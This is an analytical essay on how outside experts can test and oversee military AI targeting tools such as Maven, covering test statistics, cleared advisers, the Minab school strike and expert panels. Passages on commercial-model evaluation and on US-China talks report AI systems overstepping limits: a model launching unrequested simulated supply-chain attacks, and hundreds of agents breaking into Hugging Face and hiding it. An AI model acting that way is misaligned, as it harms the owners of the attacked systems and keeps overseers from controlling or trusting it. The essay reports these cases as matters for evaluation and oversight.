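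Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how often forces use the program. If software misidentified 1% of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran and nobody caught the errors, 130 strikes would go to the wrong place. At 0.1% there would be 13. Testers would need about 39,000 trials without a misidentification to show with 95% confidence that a campaign of that size would produce fewer than one such error on average.

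Even then, the trials have to be independent. Three hundred photographs from one flight over one airfield show mostly the same vehicles, in the same light and from the same angle. If they fall into 30 groups of near-identical pictures, the testers have run closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound goes back up to about 10%.

The test conditions also have to match those in the field. Suppose the program never misreads a vehicle in daylight but misreads 4% of them at dusk, and 15 of the 300 test pictures show vehicles at dusk. The chance that it gets all 15 right is 0.96^15, or about 54%, so the testers will more often than not see no errors and report a failure rate below 1%. That figure is correct for the test's mix of daylight and dusk, but if the army fights half its battles at dusk, the true rate will be 2%.

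Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven AI system was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

A software update causes a similar problem. The testers collected their 300 results on the old version, and a retrained model can fail on pictures that the old one handled well. Engineers can sometimes show that a change could not have affected recognition, for instance if they only altered the colours on the map, but they can rarely show this for a retrained neural network. Bloomberg, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, reported that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions may well have made Maven safer, but an expert who had studied its test results in January would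 have known rather little about the updated version.

Comparing test results with human performance can make them more useful. Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in April 2023 that forces should measure how often people make errors in a simulator and put machines through the same scenarios. He argued that if the machine produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses, it would be unethical not to delegate to it. The comparison is sensible, but testers would need roughly 2,300 trials of the humans and as many of the machine to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% rate reliably.

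Other witnesses at the hearing described what such a test would miss. Kenneth Payne of King's College London said some machines would do jobs with no human equivalent, such as flying in a swarm of 10,000, which leaves nothing to compare them with. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe asked whether a new AI tool might change the culture and incentives of the organisation that adopts it. A test of the software alone can't detect that, because the people whose habits might change aren't involved.

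An official who tells a panel that a system "passed all its tests" leaves out most of what the panel needs to know, including how many trials there were, how similar they were, who chose the conditions, what counted as a failure and which version the testers used. Even after 40 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 7%. The Pentagon's testing office collects this kind of data, but outside advisers often don't see it. Even an honest briefing can't establish that a system is safe, although one admitted fault may be enough to establish that it is unsafe.

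### The cleared adviser's bargain

An outside scientist normally needs a security clearance to see detailed test data on a secret weapon. In return, she promises never to disclose what she learns, and officials check what she writes on the subject before she publishes it. She may tell a minister that a system failed in 9 trials out of 200, but in public she can say at most that she has concerns, which her critics can't check. She can't confirm the figure even if a newspaper prints it. Her silence may help the programme, because a ministry can truthfully say that independent scientists have reviewed it.

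The American advisory group JASON has accepted secrecy in return for access since 1960. Its members choose their own colleagues, and many hold high-level clearances. They spend part of each summer on technical problems that government agencies pay them to study. In 1966 four scientists working through JASON examined whether the United States would gain from using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and they argued strongly that it would not. Their report stayed secret for about 35 years, so it could influence policy only through the few officials who could read it, and opponents of the war could not cite it.

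The 1995 study *Nuclear Testing* is a better example of what clearances make possible. The energy department wanted to know whether the United States could keep its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without further explosive tests. JASON's physicists worked with experienced designers from the weapons laboratories to review the design history, test data and signs of ageing for each type of weapon the country planned to keep. They concluded that the United States could have high confidence in those weapons, and published their conclusions and main reasons in a short unclassified summary. A group without clearances could not have done this work, because the data it used were secret.

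The study also shows how experts can conclude more than the rule of three allows. JASON cited about 150 tests of modern weapon types over the previous 20 years. Even if all 150 had been clean trials of a single design, the count alone would show only that the failure rate was below about 2%. The scientists could conclude more because they understood the physics well enough to work out how far a weapon exceeded the minimum it needed to function, and then judge whether ageing was likely to use up that margin.

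In January 2017 JASON completed *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. JASON praised the progress of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, but said these networks were weak in qualities that military engineers demand, including reliability, accountability and ease of verification. Because a network contains millions or billions of learned values, engineers could not work out how it would respond to every input. JASON doubted that the usual methods of checking software would work on such systems and saw this as a possible obstacle to using them in weapons.

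JASON's public report on AI dealt with the technology in general. The Pentagon set up Project Maven three months later, and JASON has published no study testing Maven or any other fielded targeting system. A clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets, and someone in the programme still has to ask for a study and hand over the data.

In March 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office ended the contract through which JASON worked. It gave MITRE, the non-profit company that manages the group, about a month to close out the work, and said the decision made economic sense. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, then supported JASON temporarily. Later that year Congress told the Pentagon in the annual defence act to seek JASON's advice again.

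The group survived, and in 2024 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, published a JASON study on research security. It is harder to establish how much JASON now does for the Pentagon, or whether any of that work concerns AI, because agencies don't announce all their classified studies.

The 2019 episode shows another drawback of accepting secrecy in exchange for access. A cleared adviser can lose access to the programme when a contract ends but must still keep its secrets, while a critic who works from public documents can continue whatever the ministry thinks of her.

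On balance, accepting secrecy in return for access suits a question like the one in 1995, where the deciding officials want an answer and the scientists can publish the gist of it. It works badly if the officials don't want the answer, because the adviser can't take her evidence to the people who might force them to listen. She could partly address this before the work starts by asking for an unclassified summary by a fixed date and permission to brief named legislators who hold clearances. Arms inspectors use a narrower arrangement called managed access, which lets them answer one agreed question without seeing unrelated secrets.

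### How evaluators test commercial models

Outside evaluators already have more access to commercial AI than any outside panel is publicly known to have had to a military targeting system. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests some leading models before companies release them. In September 2026 it reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of the runs, all simulated, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside Astra's assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

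Ten runs would find this behaviour in Astra about 97% of the time, but in Sol only about half the time. Unlike a panel in a briefing, the institute could run a scenario many times, compare two models and remove a safeguard to see what the model would do without it. It also published figures that other people can argue about.

The access still depends on the company's consent, because no British law requires a developer to hand over a model before release. A company that disliked the results could be less helpful next time. A simulation also leaves some doubt about what the model would do on a real network.

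Defence ministries could copy parts of this arrangement, but targeting systems are harder to evaluate because their output depends on secret intelligence, which a ministry may guard more closely than the software. An evaluator can test a general-purpose model on an invented network. But evaluators could test Claude, the model that Maven used, for months without learning whether Maven's records describe a certain building correctly, a question that mattered a great deal in Minab.

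### Reconstructing the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Independent investigators could not visit the site. Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out of the country, and victims' families feared punishment for speaking, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026).

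Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, still identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its researchers worked through dozens of sources and rebuilt family trees to link siblings, cousins and parents. When a local prosecutor announced 156 deaths in April, Airwars looked for an independent source for each name rather than simply accept the Iranian government's list. It leaves two children out of its minimum death count because only one source mentions them.

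It is also fairly clear that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Specialists at the Open Source Munitions Portal, which Airwars runs jointly with Armament Research Services, identified it from photographs of fragments. The research group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval compound next door, with smoke already rising near the school. The United States is the only participant in the war known to have Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified and analysed 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath, and Amnesty International drew on footage, satellite images and three independent sources with direct information. AP could not establish how many missiles hit the school itself.

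US officials have said much less on the record. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), told a House committee that his staff had checked 39 reported incidents and that only the one at the school "correlated with a US strike", but he did not accept responsibility for it. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had done it. Airwars therefore grades the strike as "likely" American and will change the grade to "declared" only if officials acknowledge the strike on the record.

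Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials, who have told several news organisations broadly the same story. They say the school building once belonged to the naval base and the main US target database still listed it as military. An analyst reportedly noticed a change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't linked to that database.

Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. AP's source says the analyst identified the building as a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst flagged changes at the site. If AP's source is right, the military had recorded that the building was a school and then lost that information, whereas a note about new walls would have left someone to work out what they were for. Nobody outside the government has published the note.

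Anyone who buys satellite images can check whether the change at the site was visible. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial images showing a finished wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted play markings in 2018.

The weakness of the database was also known. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its replacement is years late. According to The Decoder, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that staff there knew the list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office. Auditors and insiders had enough access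 to find the underlying problem years before the strike, but it still wasn't fixed in time.

### What nobody outside knows about the AI

The most detailed claims about AI come from a Bloomberg investigation, for which more than two dozen current and former US officials spoke anonymously. They said planners had compressed weeks of work into days and had to reassess more than a thousand potential targets. Some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government kept primary responsibility for the quality of the information that went into Maven, though users often understood this differently in practice. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions.

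These claims are plausible and fit the known weakness of the database, but they come from anonymous sources describing an unpublished inquiry. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

The public information fits several versions of events. Maven may have proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list, or only displayed an entry that a planner had chosen long before. The person who approved it may have looked at it for ten minutes or for ten seconds. According to The Decoder, Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ran an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Each version would call for a different remedy. Engineers should look at the ranking if Maven placed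 the school too high, but a better ranking wouldn't help much if the reviewer had no time to assess the target.

Satellite pictures and missile fragments can't settle this, so investigators would need Maven's logs, the history of the database entry, the approval record and a chance to question the people involved. Amnesty International asked for something close to this when it called for an investigation into how the military may have used AI in assessing intelligence, choosing targets and taking precautions, with the results made public.

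A fairly small test before the war could have shown whether Maven flagged buildings with outdated labels. Testers could have put 30 such buildings into a copy of the system and counted how many it flagged. If it flagged none, they could have said with 95% confidence that it caught fewer than about one in ten, and the staff who expected it to catch them would have known that it usually didn't. Officials may have run such a test, but there is no public record of one.

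The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike should contain much of the missing evidence. In 2021 the department took less than a month to accept responsibility for a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. After the Iran strike, by contrast, it delayed an intelligence review, according to a July CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although officials described it as all but complete. The Bloomberg story, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, also quotes a Pentagon official who said the investigation was still going on.

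By 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still given no official cause for the strike, 72news.ru reported. A provision in the House defence bill would require it to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but under that wording the Pentagon would still decide when the report was complete.

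## Independence and standing: why a government would believe outside experts

Experts who have seen the test results still achieve little if officials don't believe them. Officials may suspect that an expert has a stake in the answer, or see no reason to think she knows more than their own staff.

### Independent of whom?

Calling an expert independent means little without saying what she is independent of. A professor with a permanent university post doesn't need a salary from the ministry, but the ministry may have picked her for the panel, and she may be hoping for a defence grant for her laboratory.

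| Tie | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who picks the members, and who can drop them? | The British defence ministry invited the members of its AI ethics panel |
| Pay | Who funds the work? | The British foreign ministry paid for GC REAIM's policy notes |
| Employer | Whom do members work for the rest of the week? | A serving Australian officer advised GC REAIM |
| Future contracts | Could members or their employers profit from the advice? | An engineer from BAE Systems joined the British panel |
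| Nationality | Will a rival state see them as the other side's experts? | JASON's members hold American security clearances |

Independence is different from competence, which is knowing the subject, and from standing, which is being taken seriously by those in power. A jury of citizens drawn by lot would be independent of the arms industry but couldn't assess a neural network. The engineers who built Maven are competent to judge it but have strong reasons to defend it. A committee of famous retired generals who sit on company boards and have never trained a model would lack both independence and competence, but might still impress a legislature.

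Some arithmetic shows why ties matter. Suppose a minister thinks a new targeting tool is equally likely to be good enough to field or not. The supplier's engineer would endorse a good tool 95% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. If she endorses this one, the minister should put the chance that it is good at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%,

which is hardly more than he believed before. An outsider with no stake might endorse 90% of good tools and 20% of bad ones. Her endorsement should move him to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%.

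The minister learns much more from the supplier's engineer if she objects. She would object to only 5% of good tools but to 20% of bad ones, so the chance that the tool is good falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. Likewise, Anthropic's statement that its model wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons deserved attention because the company risked losing military business by making it. The minister learns little when a campaigner who opposes nearly all such weapons objects, but would learn a lot if she approved.

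The minister doesn't know these percentages and has to guess them from the expert's reputation. If he wrongly assumes that a neutral scientist objects to everything, he will ignore her objection even though she is independent and correct.

### How experts came to shape nuclear arms control

The best-known theory of how experts influence governments is the political scientist Peter Haas's account of epistemic communities. His *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* (Haas, 1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for valid knowledge and a policy project.

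The causal beliefs separate such a community from an interest group. Haas expected its members to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined those beliefs, whereas a lobby would keep arguing. In disputes over whaling, he distinguished the scientists who studied whales from the managers of the whaling industry and from environmental campaigners.

The process begins with officials who understand a problem too poorly to know their own interests. They may not realise this until a crisis. They then turn to specialists, who explain the likely results of each choice and so help define what the government wants. The specialists' influence lasts longer if some of them get posts in ministries or international secretariats.

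Haas did not claim that this always works. He noted that earlier research had found that scientists had only small, short-lived effects on American policy, and that politics tends to settle an issue when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps. Leaders also ask for advice to justify decisions they have already made, and can blame the experts if those decisions turn out badly.

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the theory to nuclear weapons. Nobody had experience of a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might start. American strategists, economists and physicists argued that missile defences could make both sides less safe. A country that expected to shoot down most incoming missiles might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Adler traced these ideas from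 the American experts to their government, then to the Soviet Union, and finally into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences.

The scientists had good access to government through the President's Science Advisory Committee. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had earlier directed the staff of a study that convinced him the United States could not protect its people in a global nuclear war. He later became President Kennedy's science adviser.

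Soviet policy changed between 1967, when the premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected President Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences, and 1972, when his government signed a treaty limiting them. But the cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work gave both governments other reasons to sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues instead that the treaty succeeded because it served people who wanted disarmament, stability or an American advantage, so they could all support it without agreeing on what arms control was for.

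*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in START I, the 1991 agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons, Washington's idea of stability prevailed over Moscow's. Both governments used the word but meant different things by it. This doesn't refute Adler's account of 1972, but it means that shared expert vocabulary in a treaty is poor evidence that experts persuaded both sides. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the networks of scientists behind American-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, describes programmes that showed promise, many of which later faltered. Experts may be better at starting cooperation than at protecting it when relations between governments worsen.

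It is unclear how united the experts have to be. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, hypothesised that a more cohesive community is more likely to be highly influential. Adler's arms controllers were several factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals.

### Do AI experts meet the conditions?

AI experts don't share causal beliefs on the largest questions. Some leading researchers think that advanced AI could escape human control and kill most of humanity, while others think today's methods won't produce anything close to such a system. Specialists in military AI disagree about whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians by aiming better or endanger them by making attacks easier to order.

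GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which the commission sent to the UN before finishing its main report, states that AI may improve precision and compliance with the law of war, and that inaccurate AI may make indiscriminate attacks more likely. Both statements can be true of different systems, but a minister can't learn from them which one applies to the system he is about to buy. The commission listed "crosstalk, incommensurability, and discursive dissonance" among the obstacles to agreement.

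Experts agree much more on narrower points. Few would dispute that image recognition can fail in conditions unlike those in its training data, or that busy operators can put too much trust in what a screen shows them. If Haas is right, outsiders should therefore have a better chance of changing how armed forces test a targeting tool than of deciding whether they have one.

Many officials are sure they want these systems, even though they are uncertain how the systems will behave. Brigadier James Davis, who plans the Australian army's future, said the army "must expand its use of AI" or face a marked disadvantage, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). An official who believes this will ask experts how to adopt AI well and may not be open to advice against adopting it.

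The route into government is the easiest condition to meet. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the Pentagon policy office that oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 and later sat on GC REAIM. People like him know which official can change a rule and what that official worries about, but they may find it harder to criticise a policy they helped to write.

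### The Global Commission's ties and results

The Dutch foreign ministry set up GC REAIM and asked a think tank in The Hague to run the commission's secretariat. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. Its 17 commissioners came from countries including Ghana, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and China, but none were from Russia. Another 31 experts advised them, and from July 2024 the commission met in five regions.

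The British foreign ministry funded a series of policy notes by the advisers but apparently didn't choose their subjects. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025), one of the notes, states that the experts had full discretion over topics.

Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth's position is more awkward. He directed the Australian army's office for robotic and autonomous systems while serving on the advisory group. He has a doctorate in computer science and practical experience that most academics lack. But his army welcomed the appointment as a chance to have a say, and Davis said his work for both the army and the commission focused on expanding the army's use of AI. Hepworth's advice may have been completely impartial, but a sceptical reader would give more weight to a warning from him than to reassurance.

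GC REAIM was probably more independent of any one government than of governments in general. It named the defence ministries that commented on its drafts but didn't say what they had asked for. Its commissioners included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, so the commission wasn't just a group of government loyalists.

In its final report of September 2025, the commission made five core recommendations. It asked states to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, including by spelling out which uses are unlawful. It called for a legally binding commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. It asked each state to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with rigorous testing and training. It also recommended a permanent dialogue between states, companies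 and civil society, and a network of experts to help states that lack the skills.

The nuclear recommendation is the most specific, but its wording is imprecise. The commission wanted agreement "at a legally binding level" but then said that states could pursue it through national policy declarations, which another state usually can't enforce.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told an October 2025 event on the GC REAIM report that its real value would "be measured by the actions it inspires". So far, few actions can be clearly traced to it. The Netherlands had tabled a follow-on General Assembly resolution on military AI by the time of the event, but it had sponsored the first one in 2024, before the commission reported. The UN secretary-general had also recommended a similar permanent dialogue, and several nuclear powers already had a policy of human control. There is no public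 sign yet that a defence ministry has changed a contract, a test or a rule of use because of the report.

The commission's best claim to influence is over an earlier text, the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 military AI summit in Seoul, which 63 states endorsed. The commission told the UN that it had contributed to the Blueprint. This is plausible, because commissioners took part in the summit, but the commission didn't identify any passage it had changed. Afina and Persi Paoli complain of a similar problem in the UN's own open consultations, where contributors can't tell how far their submissions shaped the final text. China did not endorse the Blueprint, even though a Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, was a commissioner.

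### Company engineers on defence panels

The US National Security Commission on AI had deeper commercial ties. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In March 2021 the commission recommended large increases in government spending on AI. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave those four companies places on a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

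This doesn't show that the companies won the work because of the commission's advice. They were the obvious bidders, and the military needed cloud services anyway. But several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain if the government spent more on AI, so their support for spending was weak evidence that the money was needed.

Defence panels still need people who know the systems. A philosopher may recommend that a tool log every decision without knowing that the log will omit what the operator saw on the screen. An engineer who has built similar software will spot this and may know what it would cost to fix. Engineers who have left the industry can help, although their knowledge soon goes out of date and some hold shares in companies in the industry.

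Panels can publish members' interests and ask members to leave the room when their employer's contract is discussed. These measures work for a decision between two suppliers, but they do little about the interest that all suppliers share in larger budgets and lighter testing. For a panel that judges particular systems, it seems better to call company engineers as witnesses and leave the conclusions to members with no contracts at stake. A panel that writes technical standards has more reason to include company engineers as members, because a standard that engineers can't implement won't protect anyone.

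### Did unofficial talks lead to the Biden-Xi statement?

Experts whom Washington trusts may have no standing in Beijing. One response is to hold unofficial dialogues between specialists and former officials from both countries, who can discuss ideas their governments haven't approved. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. Participants discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how closely humans should supervise them.

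The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 and mostly involve scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

President Biden and President Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement wasn't legally binding and included no way to verify compliance. Neither government had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much.

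Unofficial experts may well have helped bring about the agreement, since the timing fits and Fu Ying knew how to reach Chinese officials. But the American side of it has a simpler explanation. In 2021 Schmidt's commission urged the government to affirm publicly its existing policy that only humans could authorise nuclear use, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. The Pentagon put a version of the policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and the United States made a similar pledge with Britain and France that year. American and Chinese officials then held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The outside experts whose role is best documented sat on Schmidt's commission, which Congress had created.

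China's reasons are harder to establish. It hadn't joined the pledge by the three Western powers but later changed its mind. The Brookings and Tsinghua talks could have reassured Chinese specialists that the commitment wasn't a trap. Chinese leaders may equally have wanted an easy success at their last meeting with Biden. Without Chinese documents from before the Lima meeting, it is plausible but unproven that the talks contributed. There is less reason to credit the scientists' dialogue, because its Beijing proposals didn't deal with nuclear launch decisions.

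The two governments have since set up a wider official dialogue. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments also agreed to create a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

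Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The planned exchanges are not closely related to targeting software, and Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

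The incident channel resembles an idea from outside government. In 2021, Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, and GC REAIM's members discussed one too. But a crisis in the summer of 2026 probably did more to get officials' attention. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. This looks like the kind of shock Haas described, and it could have led the governments to a warning channel even without an expert proposal.

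Experts could have more influence over how the channel works. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. The threshold would need to be high enough to avoid too many trivial reports but low enough that warnings could arrive before the damage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

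### What the Red Cross's standing rests on

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has standing with nearly every government, including governments at war with each other. It is a private Swiss organisation run by Swiss citizens. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which give the ICRC the right to visit prisoners of war and let it offer its services to both sides in a conflict. A government that shuts it out may lose a way to check on its own captured soldiers, so even armies that dislike its advice have a reason to keep talking to it.

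Governments provide most of the ICRC's money, which would raise serious doubts about an ordinary expert panel's independence. The ICRC protects its neutrality mainly by its conduct, working on both sides of the front and declining to say which side is right. Its authority comes from the law of war and long experience of what weapons do to people, not from an ability to test neural networks.

ICRC delegates who visit a prison normally report what they find only to the authorities that run it. In return for this confidentiality, they can usually go back, talk to prisoners alone and check whether anything has improved. Under the rules of the International Criminal Court, the ICRC can generally refuse to let its staff testify, because a commander might turn delegates away if they could later appear as witnesses against him.

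The drawback of this confidentiality became clear at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq. In October 2003, ICRC delegates saw prisoners held naked in dark cells there and demanded an explanation from the officers in charge. American guards went on abusing prisoners that autumn. The ICRC gave the authorities a detailed report in February 2004, but the public learned of the abuse only in late April, when the American broadcaster CBS showed the guards' own photographs. The ICRC could have warned the public months earlier, but it might then have lost access to thousands of other prisoners.

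The ICRC speaks openly about the law on weapons, as it did in the campaign against blinding lasers, and since 2021 it has called for new treaty rules on autonomous weapons. It makes these arguments without revealing what its delegates have seen. If delegates found that targeting software had mistaken an ambulance for a military truck, the ICRC would normally raise this privately with the army responsible, and diplomats negotiating a treaty might never hear of it. It allows itself to speak publicly about violations only when they are serious and repeated, private approaches have failed, publicity would help the victims, and its delegates witnessed the violations or reliable sources have established them. A single software error that killed a few people would probably not meet that standard.

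## What it costs a government to ignore or close an expert body

An army that shuts out the Red Cross may lose its best source of news about its own captured soldiers. Few expert bodies can withhold anything as valuable. A panel that judges targeting software has to rely on a law, a legislature, the press, suppliers or allies to create consequences for a ministry that ignores it. The ministry may also face fewer consequences for closing the panel than for ignoring it.

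### How ignoring advice becomes expensive

A law can make expert advice a condition of a programme's next step, for example by forbidding a ministry to order full production of a weapon until an expert report has reached the legislature. Officials who went ahead without the report would be breaking the law, and the ministry's lawyers and finance staff would be reluctant to sign the papers. But such a law usually requires only that the report exist, so the ministry can proceed even if the report is damning.

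Legislators can also make funding conditional. In the US defence act for 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of attacks on suspected drug boats. It could likewise withhold part of a weapons budget when the Pentagon ignores an expert panel. The threat is weaker if ministers think legislators won't risk a programme that employs people in their districts.

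A minister who is publicly exposed for ignoring or closing an expert body loses votes, or at least faces criticism in parliament. This only works if the experts have a right to publish and an audience that cares about what they find. Few people are likely to care about a report on the layout of a targeting screen until something goes wrong.

A programme that depends on a few skilled engineers suffers if they leave or their employer pulls out. Expert criticism can give them a reason to go, and a ministry may seek expert approval to persuade them to stay. The ministry's loss depends on how quickly it can replace them.

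A government whose armed forces share data, bases or equipment with allies can lose some of their cooperation. An ally whose lawyers distrust a system can refuse to buy it, or can keep its own intelligence out of it. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence on suspected drug boats because it thought the American attacks on them were illegal. The attacks continued, so the US government evidently thought it could do without the help.

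A ministry may face several of these costs at once, none of them certain. If *L* is the size of a loss and *p* the chance that somebody imposes it, the expected cost of ignoring advice is

*c* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

A ministry may follow or ignore the same advice depending on how much it expects to lose by ignoring it. Suppose that following a panel's advice would cost the ministry £30 million in delays, while ignoring it would carry a 10% chance that parliament cuts £200 million from the ministry's budget. The expected loss from ignoring the panel is £20 million, so the ministry carries on. If there is also a 10% chance that a supplier will withdraw, and replacing it would cost £150 million, the expected loss rises to £35 million and the ministry should follow the advice. But if a rival could take over the supplier's work for £20 million, the expected loss falls to £22 million and the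 ministry can again afford to ignore the panel.

### The Google protest and the Defense Innovation Board

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that Defence Secretary Jim Mattis then asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more such protests. A campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons added to the pressure.

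The Pentagon had set up the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to get advice from leaders in business and science. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who also led the National Security Commission on AI. The board spent 15 months on the study and, according to its *AI Principles*, drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. It held two public sessions at universities and three round tables, whose participants included retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control campaigners, and tested the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. In a longer supporting document, the board mentions 13 meetings of a working group that included officials from partner countries.

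The board proposed five principles and twelve further recommendations on 31 October 2019. The Pentagon announced its adoption of the principles on 24 February 2020, 116 days later. *A Closer Look*, published by the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives the adopted text, which has the same headings as the board's version but different wording.

| Principle | What the board proposed | What the Pentagon adopted |
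|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Humans should remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Staff will remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts should understand the systems | Relevant personnel will understand the systems |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness | Test safety, security and effectiveness |
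| Governable | Allow humans or automatic devices to shut down a system that shows unintended escalatory or other behaviour | Be able to shut down a system that shows unintended behaviour |

Some of these changes strengthened the text. The Pentagon changed what the department "should" do to what it "will" do, and its phrase "relevant personnel" could include the officer who uses a system as well as the engineer who understands it. But the Pentagon also removed responsibility for outcomes, the explicit mention of escalation, and the words "human or automated" from the principle on shutting systems down. Klare reports that the board had added those words late because some members thought the draft left too much to chance.

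Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave a competitive reason for adopting the principles, saying that the nation that successfully implemented AI principles would "lead in AI for many years" (Lopez, 2020, *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*). The Pentagon evidently did not expect the principles to hold it back much.

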